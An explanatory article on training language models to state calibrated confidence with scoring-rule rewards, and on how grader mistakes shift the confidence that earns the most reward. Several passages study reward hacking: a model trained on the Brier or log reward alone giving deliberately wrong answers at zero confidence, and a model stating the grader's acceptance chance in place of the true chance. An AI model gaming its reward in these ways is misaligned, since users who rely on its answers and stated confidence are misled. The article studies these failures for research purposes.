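# How Wrong Correctness Labels Pull a Model's Stated Confidence Toward Hedged Values

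## How are models trained to state their confidence?

A language model's stated confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is correct. Asked for the year of a treaty, a model might answer "1648" and add "80%". The confidence is *calibrated* if answers given 80% are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. A reader can then use it to decide which answers need checking. Without special training, most language models are poorly calibrated, and they are usually overconfident. Researchers therefore train models by scoring the stated number against a correctness label, a 0 or 1 that records whether the answer was right. The label comes from a grader, which may be a string comparison, a program, a second language model or a person. Graders make mistakes, and a model trained on mistaken labels scores best by stating a confidence that is usually less extreme than its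 true chance of being right.

### Training on correctness alone

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most models that reason at length before answering were trained with some form of it. The common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

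A reward of this kind favours guessing. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" has a reward of 0. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They also give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost every question and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

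The correctness reward does not depend on any confidence the model states. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model states 5% or 99%, so nothing in the training corrects an inflated number. Experiments have repeatedly found that the stated numbers are too high, though the lack of correction does not by itself explain why they are too high rather than too low.

### Proper scoring rules

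The remedy comes from weather forecasting, where in 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and the outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and *strictly proper* if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

Here q is the stated confidence, p is the true chance of being correct (given what the model can know), and c is the correctness label. The Brier score is (q − c)². Lower is better, so the score takes a minus sign when used as a reward. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that both sign conventions appear in the literature and often cause confusion.

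With a label that is always right, c is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected Brier reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q. It is zero at q = p and negative everywhere else, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. If p = 0.7, stating 0.7 has an expected reward of −0.21, stating 0.5 has −0.25, and stating 1 has −0.30. Overstating by 0.3 therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.09, the square of the error.

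The other standard rule is the log score, which gives a reward of ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), also peaks at q = p. The worst possible Brier reward is −1, but the log reward falls without limit as the confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1.

### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

The standard way of putting a proper scoring rule into the training of reasoning models is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. A year later *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) still treated it as the state of the art among reinforcement-learning methods for balancing accuracy against calibration. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, discusses its uncertainty and ends with a number between 0 and 1. The reward is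 correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

R = c − (q − c)².

With full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. With zero confidence, both earn 0.

Adding p, the expected value of c, to the expected Brier reward above gives an expected RLCR reward of p² − (q − p)². Both parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove follow from this expression. For any given answer, the best confidence is q = p. At that confidence, the expected reward is p², which grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

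The second part needs the correctness term. Without it, an honest model's expected reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get the maximum reward by answering nonsense with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on four datasets with the Brier reward alone and then with the log reward alone, and accuracy fell to practically zero in every case.

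The weight on the squared error also matters. If it counts double, an honest model's expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer earns more than a sincere attempt. When Tan and colleagues tested this reward, accuracy on the hardest questions of one reading dataset was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% under a plain correctness reward. Accuracy collapsed entirely on one set of mathematics problems but barely moved on another, which suggests that whether a model learns to answer wrong on purpose depends on details of the training run. Adding the log score to a fixed correctness reward creates a similar problem. The log score's penalty has no bound, so when an answer is unlikely enough to be correct, the combined reward again favours giving one that is certain to be wrong.

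### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is one of two measures that recur in this literature. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. It then takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers labelled correct, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, if 60 out of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 45 of them are labelled correct, that bin has a gap of 0.15. If the other 40 have a confidence of 0.3 and 12 are labelled correct, their gap is zero, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

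AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Halving every stated confidence would leave AUROC unchanged, though it could make the ECE much worse.

A well-known limitation of ECE is that it can be zero even when a model's stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right on 60% of questions and states 60% every time, all its answers fall into a single bin where the average confidence equals the share correct. Its ECE is then zero, but its AUROC is 0.5. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for never reporting ECE on its own.

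*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that for ECE and the other calibration measures then in use, replacing every prediction with the average of all predictions never raises the measured error, on any sample. In the paper's example, the true chances lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an error that shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, while one who reports each true chance exactly has an error of at least one third, because without bins each distinct prediction is compared with a single outcome. Binning makes this failure less severe, but the measure still favors the constant prediction.

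The Brier score does penalise the constant forecaster. In the 60% example, its score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and using any real information about which answers are right would lower it. This is a good reason to train on the Brier score and use ECE only as a diagnostic.

ECE can also improve for reasons unrelated to confidence. A model that always states 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate, so its ECE drops whenever it gets better at the task, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns.

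### What the training achieves

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used a modified version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each of the 20,000 training questions came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both relevant paragraphs, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the training data contained many questions on which the model should be unsure. The test used 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs included.

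| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward (RLVR) | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.37 under ordinary training (RLVR) to 0.03, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The RLVR figures are exactly those of a model that states 100% confidence in every answer. Its error rate is 37%, its ECE and Brier score are both 0.37, and its stated confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. RLVR is a weak baseline because its training never involved confidence, and the researchers asked for the number only afterwards. A better baseline is the third row, in which a second model of the same size was trained to predict which RLVR answers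 were correct. RLCR still performs better, though by a much smaller margin, and does not need a second model.

A constant forecaster with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.235. A model could therefore achieve most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 by learning only its average accuracy. The AUROC of 0.69, though moderate, is the evidence that RLCR taught the model more than that.

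On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost equal accuracy. On six question sets unlike the HotpotQA training data, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for RLVR. This is a large improvement, but stated confidence that differs from accuracy by an average of 21 points is still a poor guide for users.

Later work varies the recipe:

- Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, dispense with reinforcement learning. They fine-tune the model directly on a Brier score averaged over the probabilities it assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to 100, and they prove that the best result is to put all the probability on the value nearest the true chance. On HotpotQA this cut the ECE of a Llama model from 0.48 to 0.04, but that of a Qwen model only from 0.63 to 0.42.
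- Tan and colleagues construct a family of rewards that all peak at q = p but differ in whether a miss on the high side or on the low side costs more. Models trained with them tended to err in the cheaper direction.
- Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, have the model list several answers with a confidence for each.
- Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applies the Brier reward to agents that act over many steps, and scores the confidence at each step against the final success or failure of the task.

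The theorems describe which stated confidence gets the highest reward, but a training run may not reach it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that GRPO reinforces only the confidence values that the model produces while sampling. A model that almost never states 40% therefore has little chance to learn when 40% would be right.

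### Where the label comes from

These training methods all treat the correctness label c as the truth. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that each question has a well-defined set of correct answers, and their reward depends on whether the model's answer belongs to that set. In the experiments, a grader supplies c. Damani and colleagues used exact string matching for HotpotQA and an automatic checker called math-verify for mathematics. For several of their test sets, they used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered "YES" or "NO". Finlay and colleagues define correctness as the output of the task's verifier.

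The proof in Damani and colleagues' appendix holds for any binary signal. It shows that the best confidence to state is the probability that the signal is 1, which is the true chance of being correct only if the grader is accurate. Damani and colleagues report that grader errors can be significant in mathematics datasets and can destabilise training, and they kept only problems with numerical answers so that grading would be nearly perfect. Tan and colleagues list as their first limitation that noise in the evaluation may carry over into the confidence estimates.

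A grader can make two kinds of errors. A *false negative* is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. For example, an exact string match fails if the reference is "United States" and the model writes "USA". A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct. This happens when the reference is wrong and the model makes the same mistake, or when a set of software tests misses a bug in the model's program.

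The false-negative rate, n, is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a model gives 600 correct and 400 wrong answers, and the grader rejects 60 of the correct ones and accepts 20 of the wrong ones. Then n is 0.10, f is 0.05, and the grader is right 92% of the time. A grader that rejected no correct answers and accepted 80 wrong ones would also be right 92% of the time, but n would be zero and f would be 0.20.

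## What confidence earns the most when the grader makes mistakes?

When a grader makes mistakes, a model earns the most reward by stating the chance that the grader will accept its answer, which usually differs from the chance that the answer is right. Weather forecasts are also graded against reports that contain mistakes, such as pilots' reports of icing and spotters' reports of tornadoes. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* warns that ignoring such errors is misleading about how good a forecast is.

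If the error rates are fixed, a few lines of algebra give the effect on confidence. Two results are well established: the formula for the chance that the grader accepts an answer, and the fact that proper scoring rules reward stating that chance as one's confidence. The later calculations of how much reward is at stake are original derivations from these two results, not published findings.

### The chance of being marked correct

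A grader can accept an answer in two ways. Either the answer is correct and the grader recognises it, which has probability p(1 − n), or the answer is wrong and the grader lets it through, which has probability (1 − p)f. The chance of being marked correct, m, is the sum:

m = p(1 − n) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − n)p.

The factor in front of p is the grader's informativeness, J = 1 − f − n, so the formula shortens to m = f + Jp. J is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Statisticians call it Youden's index, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe the graders in reinforcement learning.

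In the earlier example of 600 correct and 400 wrong answers, n = 0.10 and f = 0.05, so J = 0.85. The formula gives m = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.56. This matches the count, since the grader accepts 540 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, or 560 of the 1,000 answers.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general version in which the error rates can differ between examples, and they credit the fixed-rate formula to papers from 2013 and 2015. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the fixed-rate model to language-model training. They note that it assumes the error rates are the same for every question and answer, and that the grader's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. Real graders break both assumptions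 to some degree. Some, for example, accept wrong answers more often when the answers contain certain stock phrases. Cai and colleagues therefore treat f and n as effective averages. Errors that vary by question need separate treatment.

The next step is to put m in place of p in the expected Brier reward, because the label is now 1 with probability m:

−(q − m)² − m(1 − m).

Only the squared term depends on the stated confidence q, and it is zero at q = m. Every other strictly proper rule has the same optimum, because the rule now scores confidence against whether the grader accepts the answer. Olmin and Lindsten (2022) make this point about classifiers in general in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives the same optimum for reasoning models, with the verifier's verdict as the label.

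This happens even if the model has no access to f or n. If the grader accepts 86% of answers of a certain kind, stating 86% confidence on those answers earns the highest average reward, and training reinforces whatever earns more.

The scoring rule is therefore still proper, but for the event that the grader marks the answer correct, rather than the event that it is correct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in tasks where human annotators disagree. If a majority vote turns a 70–30 split into a single label, a model calibrated to the votes learns to predict the vote instead of the split, which the paper calls consistent for the wrong quantity. This pushes confidence toward the extremes, since a 70–30 split almost always produces the same winner, whereas random grading errors usually push confidence away from them.

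### How far the best confidence moves

The table gives the confidence that earns the most reward under three graders. The balanced grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. The strict grader rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects a fifth of the correct ones, and the lenient grader rarely rejects a correct answer but accepts a fifth of the wrong ones.

| True chance of being correct | Balanced grader (f = 0.10, n = 0.10) | Strict grader (f = 0.02, n = 0.20) | Lenient grader (f = 0.20, n = 0.02) |
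|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Under the balanced grader, an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns the most when the model states 86% confidence. This nearly triples the implied chance of error, from 5% to 14%. Under the strict grader, the best stated confidence for the same answer is 76%. Even an answer that is certain to be right earns the most at 80%, because the strict grader rejects it one time in five.

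The best confidence always lies between f and 1 − n, which matters to anyone who applies a cutoff to the stated confidence. Suppose a hospital acts on a model's answers only when the stated confidence is at least 90%. If the model has fully adapted to the balanced grader, only answers that are certain to be right pass, and the hospital discards answers with a 95% or even 99% chance of being right.

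When the two error rates are equal, a cutoff at one half stays in place, and Menon and colleagues show that it is the only cutoff that does. When the rates are unequal, it moves too. Under the strict grader, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns the most when the model states 49% confidence, so a reader would conclude that the answer is more likely wrong than right.

### The value that does not move

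To find the true chance that a grader leaves alone, set m equal to p:

f + (1 − f − n)p = p, which gives p = f/(f + n).

Call this value p₀. Subtracting it from both sides of the formula for m gives

m − p₀ = J(p − p₀).

Every confidence therefore keeps a fraction J of its distance from p₀. For the balanced grader, J = 0.80 and p₀ = 0.50, so a confidence of 0.95 moves from 0.45 above p₀ to 0.36 above it, which is 0.86.

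Grading errors pull confidence toward one half only when f and n are equal. The strict grader has p₀ = 0.02/0.22, or about 0.09, so it lowers almost every confidence a model would otherwise state. The lenient grader has p₀ of about 0.91 and raises almost every one. If a grader never accepts a wrong answer, p₀ is zero and the best confidence is (1 − n)p.

*Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) offers an intuition for this. Randomly flipping 10% of labels is statistically the same as replacing 20% of them with fair coin tosses. A biased coin extends this to unequal error rates. Imagine a grader that judges an answer perfectly with probability J and otherwise, with probability f + n, ignores the answer and tosses a coin that comes up "correct" with probability p₀ = f/(f + n). It accepts wrong answers at rate (f + n) × p₀ = f and, by the same arithmetic, rejects correct ones at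 rate n. The best confidence is therefore a weighted average of the true chance that the answer is correct and the coin's bias, p₀. For the strict grader, 22% of labels are coin tosses, and the coin comes up "correct" one time in eleven.

The word "hedged" is too simple, because confidence becomes less extreme in the sense that it moves toward p₀, which need not be one half. Olmin and Lindsten prove that label noise raises the average uncertainty of the best-rewarded predictions, but they assume that the noise is symmetric, which for right-or-wrong labels means f = n. Under the strict grader, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns the most at a stated confidence of 41%, which expresses unwarranted certainty that the answer is wrong.

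### Order survives while J is positive

A model's confidence can be badly shifted and still correctly rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. If J is positive, m rises whenever p rises, so ranking the answers by m gives the same order as ranking them by p. A model that states m for each answer therefore has the same AUROC against the truth as one that states p.

Solving the formula for p also recovers the original number, p = (m − f)/J. Menon and colleagues state this inverse alongside the formula. For the balanced grader, a stated 0.86 becomes (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95. This correction requires knowing the grader's error rates, which is a separate problem.

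Olmin and Lindsten trained a small neural network to tell apart two classes of points arranged in circles, once with clean labels and once with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on clean test data barely changed, from 99.2% with clean labels to 98.4% with flipped ones, but the second network's predictions were visibly less certain. This is because, with f = n = 0.20, the formula gives 0.80 as the best prediction for a point that certainly belongs to a class. Olmin and Lindsten also prove that the best-rewarded predictions are not calibrated to the true labels, even though they lead to the same classifications.

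When J is zero, m equals f for every answer. Liu and Chen (2018) prove in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that a noisy label carries information about the truth exactly when f + n differs from 1. If f + n equals 1, the best confidence is the same for an answer that is certainly right and one that is certainly wrong, and no later correction can separate them.

When J is negative, the grader is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, so the confidence that earns the most falls as the answer's true chance of being correct rises. Someone who knew the grader's error rates could still recover that chance from the stated confidence, but a user who took the confidence at face value would trust the wrong answers.

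### Why noise makes uninformative confidence cheap

A model could always state the same confidence, the average rate at which the grader accepts its answers, without judging each answer separately. The gain from stating the confidence that earns the most for each answer instead shrinks quickly as the grader gets worse.

Write m̄ for the average of m over all the model's answers. A model that always states m̄ has an expected Brier score of m̄(1 − m̄), where lower is better. A model that states m for each answer has an expected score equal to the average of m(1 − m). The average of m² is m̄² plus the variance of m, so this second score is

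m̄(1 − m̄) − Var(m).

The gain from informative confidence is therefore the variance of m. Since m = f + Jp, and adding a constant does not change a variance,

gain = Var(m) = J² Var(p).

With a perfect grader, the gain equals the variance of p. It falls to 64% of that variance with the balanced grader, which has J = 0.8, and to 25% with a grader that has J = 0.5.

Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 30% chance, so the average is 60% and the variance is 0.09. The noisy grader makes each kind of error 25% of the time, which gives J = 0.5.

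| What the model states | Brier score with a perfect grader | Brier score with the noisy grader |
|---|---|---|
| True chance (0.9 or 0.3) | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| Chance of acceptance (0.7 or 0.4 with the noisy grader) | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Average acceptance rate every time (0.6 or 0.55) | 0.240 | 0.2475 |

Informative confidence improves the score by 0.09 with the perfect grader, but by only a quarter as much, 0.0225, with the noisy one. In the top row, a model that reports the true chance exactly scores 0.250 with the noisy grader, slightly worse than a model that states 55% for everything, which gives no information about which answers are right.

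The randomness of individual labels does not shrink as fast as the gain. In this example, the expected total gain equals one standard deviation of its random variation after about 7 graded answers with a perfect grader, and after 40 with the noisy one. A training run of fixed length therefore has a weaker signal to learn from, and the model loses little reward by taking the easier option of stating a hedged value.

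The same errors weaken a plain correctness reward less. Raising an answer's true chance of being correct from p to p′ raises its expected correctness reward by J(p′ − p), so at J = 0.5 half of the incentive to answer correctly remains, compared with a quarter of the incentive to report informative confidence. Noisy grading can therefore be good enough to teach a model to solve problems while giving it much less incentive to learn which of its solutions are likely to be wrong.

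None of this changes the optimum, so a model with unlimited training would still state m for each answer. The J² result is about how strong the incentive is, and how much that matters depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, which enlarges small differences, including random ones. Damani and colleagues left this division out, so in their version a smaller gain directly produces a smaller update.

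### Brier and log scores under the same errors

The Brier and log scores share an optimum, but they differ in how much they penalise a model for missing it. For the Brier score, the cost of stating q when the chance of acceptance is m is (q − m)². For the log score it is

m ln(m/q) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − q)),

a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

If an answer has a 99% chance of being right, the balanced grader accepts it with probability 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.892. A model that honestly states 0.99 does worse on average than one that states 0.892, by about 0.01 in Brier score and about 0.16 in log score.

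The Brier and log scores use different units, so the raw figures exaggerate the contrast between them. It is fairer to measure each loss against what the model gains by stating 0.892 instead of an uninformative 0.5, which is 0.154 under the Brier score and 0.351 under the log score. Stating 0.99 loses 6% of that gain under the Brier score and 47% under the log score.

The gap between the Brier and log penalties grows further when the model states 100% confidence. Its expected Brier penalty is only 0.012, but its expected log penalty is infinite because the grader will sometimes reject a correct answer. Any false negative rate above zero has this effect, even if the model is always right when it claims to be certain.

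This suggests that a model with well-founded high confidence will face much more pressure to lower it under the log score than under the Brier score. The Brier score's pressure is mild near 100% confidence, so other influences, such as the model's initial overconfidence, could more easily outweigh it. This prediction is based on the size of the incentives. Damani and colleagues compared the two scores, but they did not test the prediction because they did not vary the grader's error rates. When they trained the same model on HotpotQA with a log version of the RLCR reward, its ECE (0.07) and accuracy (59.5%) were both slightly worse than with the Brier version.

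Developers who use the log score often bound it. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to rate pairs of proposed solutions from 0 to 10, and converts a rating r into the probability 0.1 + 0.08r before applying the log score. This conversion is meant to provide numerical stability, but it is the same map as the balanced grader's. If the labels are accurate, the best rating is 8.75 for a solution with an 80% chance of being right and 10 for any solution with a chance of 90% or more, so the ratings are too extreme. If the labels have error rates of 10% in both directions, the two distortions cancel and the best rating is ten times the true chance.

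### Which answer earns the most

RLCR rewards correctness as well as calibration, so grading errors could in principle also change which answer a model does best to give. With fixed error rates they don't. The expected value of the correctness label is m. Adding it to the expected Brier reward gives

m − (q − m)² − m(1 − m) = m² − (q − m)².

At the best confidence, q = m, the expected reward is m², compared with p² under a perfect grader. If J is positive, m² rises with p, so the answer most likely to be right still earns the most. Raising an answer's true chance of being right from 50% to 95% adds 0.65 to the expected reward with a perfect grader, but only 0.49 with the balanced grader and 0.41 with the strict one. If J is zero, every answer earns f², and if J is negative, the model does best by giving the answer least likely to be right.

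Rad and colleagues found the same dividing line in training with a plain correctness reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to write Python programs and corrupted the reward to produce different values of J. Accuracy on validation problems improved when J was above zero and fell when it was below. Their mathematical model of GRPO predicts that, for any positive J, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with clean labels, as long as the model sometimes produces a correct solution at the start, but it may take far longer. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect grader, where t is the number of training steps, but only in proportion to 1/t if there are any false negatives.

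RLCR also still protects against deliberately wrong answers when the grader makes mistakes. A model might give an answer so obviously invalid that the grader never accepts it, and state 0% confidence. This earns zero, while a sincere attempt earns m², which is never negative.

The log version of the reward has no such protection, and grading errors widen the gap. With the correctness label added to the log score, the expected reward at the best confidence is

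m + m ln m + (1 − m) ln(1 − m),

which is negative for any m between zero and about 0.65. With a perfect grader, an invalid answer at 0% confidence therefore beats any sincere attempt that has less than a 65% chance of being right. The balanced grader raises this threshold to 69%, and the strict grader raises it to 81%, because even good answers often fail to win acceptance.

Damani and colleagues saw the basic failure in a toy task with no grading errors. They asked a model to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws, and allowed it to answer "−1" with zero confidence if it was unsure. The model trained with the log version answered "−1" nearly every time and got none right, while the one trained with the Brier version kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The log version did not produce this failure on HotpotQA.

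## How often do graders get it wrong, and in which direction?

Graders' measured error rates range from almost zero to more than 80%. Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which lowers the stated confidence that earns the most reward. Software tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, which raises that confidence. Language-model judges make both kinds of error, in proportions that vary by task. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that the direction depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on its broad type.

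### Rejected answers and correct answers

The formula for m uses the false-negative rate n, which is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. Many studies instead report the share of rejected answers that were correct. This is easier to measure, because researchers need to recheck only the rejections, but it depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and all wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers the grader rejects 9 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, so 47% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model is right 30% of the time, the grader rejects 3 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, so only 4% of its rejections are mistakes.

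The best-known estimate, from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that 38.5% of the correctly formatted answers rejected by a popular rule-based checker were correct. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and the checker, Prime Verifier, compared the final answers with the references. It rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models re-examined these, and the researchers counted as correct the roughly 87,000 that both models accepted. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 themselves and found one mistake.

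The 38.5% is therefore a share of rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. Cai and colleagues describe it correctly in their text but label it a false-negative rate in a diagram. The actual false-negative rate, n, must have been much lower. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million, so the checker accepted up to 774,000. If nearly all of those were right, n was about 87/(87 + 774), or 10%. This estimate is rough because the million includes an unknown number of answers in the wrong format. The difference matters a lot for confidence, because an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns the most reward at a stated confidence of about 0.85 if n is 10%, but 0.58 if n is 38.5%.

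### Mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured n directly in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected answers from several models. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Three common rule-based checkers rejected 5% to 22% of the correct answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, depending on the checker and the dataset. They rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers on a set of general science questions, where answers take more varied forms.

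About 99% or more of the mathematics answers that these checkers accepted were right. The false-positive rate f can still be well above 1%, because it is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong and a checker accepts 9 of them along with 855 correct ones, about 99% of the accepted answers are right, but f is 9%. Gupta and Joshi quote a cleaner measurement by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where a rule-based checker had an n of 10.4% and an f of zero. With rates like these, p₀ is zero or close to it, so the checker pulls almost every confidence down.

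The false-negative rate also rises as models improve. Huang and colleagues found that one checker rejected about 8% of correct answers from models trained to reason at length, and fewer from weaker models. They explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. When Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,000 difficult problems, about 20% of all answers were correct but rejected by the checker. Since only some of the answers were correct, the false-negative rate must have been above 20%.

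Many of these rejections have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was a mistake. Across about 307,000 verdicts, the four checkers tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent answers. Two of the four were the same program, math-verify, with different settings. One setting accepted 79.9% and the other 53.8%, and they disagreed on half of all answer pairs. Under the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

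Damani and colleagues also got their mathematics labels from math-verify, so the confidence that earns the most reward in such training may depend on a software setting. Xin notes that papers almost never report this setting. However, her percentages do not estimate n for any model, because real models do not produce the rewritten forms equally often.

Xin also found a clear false positive. One checker treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was at least 10,000 and rejected every one below that. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

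### Short factual answers

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares eight existing graders on answers from EVOUNA. This dataset contains answers by five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to questions from two trivia and web-search collections. Feng and colleagues drew 998 answers they had not used before and had every grader score them before obtaining human labels for 400. These 400 included all 167 answers on which their own new grader disagreed with at least one of three language-model judges. They picked the other 233 at random and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

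Two annotators worked independently. They saw only the question and the answer, without the reference, and looked up the facts themselves. Their agreement was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third person settled the 44 disagreements. In the final labels, 272 answers were correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 were refusals or impossible to judge.

Some of the eight graders give partial credit. For these, Feng and colleagues define the lenient error as the average score given to wrong answers, and the strict error as the average shortfall from 1 on correct answers. The formula for m still works with these in place of f and n, because the average score is the stated confidence that minimizes the expected squared distance from a score. The last column of the table gives p₀, the value each grader pulls confidence toward.

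| Grader | Lenient error (f) | Strict error (n) | p₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.01 |
| Token overlap (F1) | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.09 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.17 |
| Learned equivalence model (BEM) | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.72 |
| Learned equivalence model (PEDANTS) | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.66 |
| Language-model judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.31 |
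| Language-model judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.27 |
| Language-model judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.12 |

Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers, probably in part because chatbots tend to answer in sentences, while references are usually a few words. In a smaller pilot, Feng and colleagues asked two models for concise answers to questions from three datasets, including HotpotQA. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. At that rate, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.55 in an answer that has a 95% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues also used exact match in their HotpotQA training, but the error rate there may well have been lower, since training on such labels rewards a model for phrasing its answers the way the references do.

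The two learned equivalence models, which are small models trained to decide whether an answer means the same as a reference, accept far more wrong answers than the other graders. Under BEM, one of the two, the stated confidence that scores best is 0.82 for an answer with a 95% chance of being right and 0.42 for one with a 5% chance. A model fully adapted to this grader would express near-even odds on answers that are almost certainly wrong.

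The three language-model judges err in the other direction, rejecting correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. This is largely because they saw only the list of reference answers, and they often mark a correct answer wrong if it isn't on the list. All three used the same DeepSeek model. Among 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a judge deciding between correct and incorrect accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the references were incomplete.

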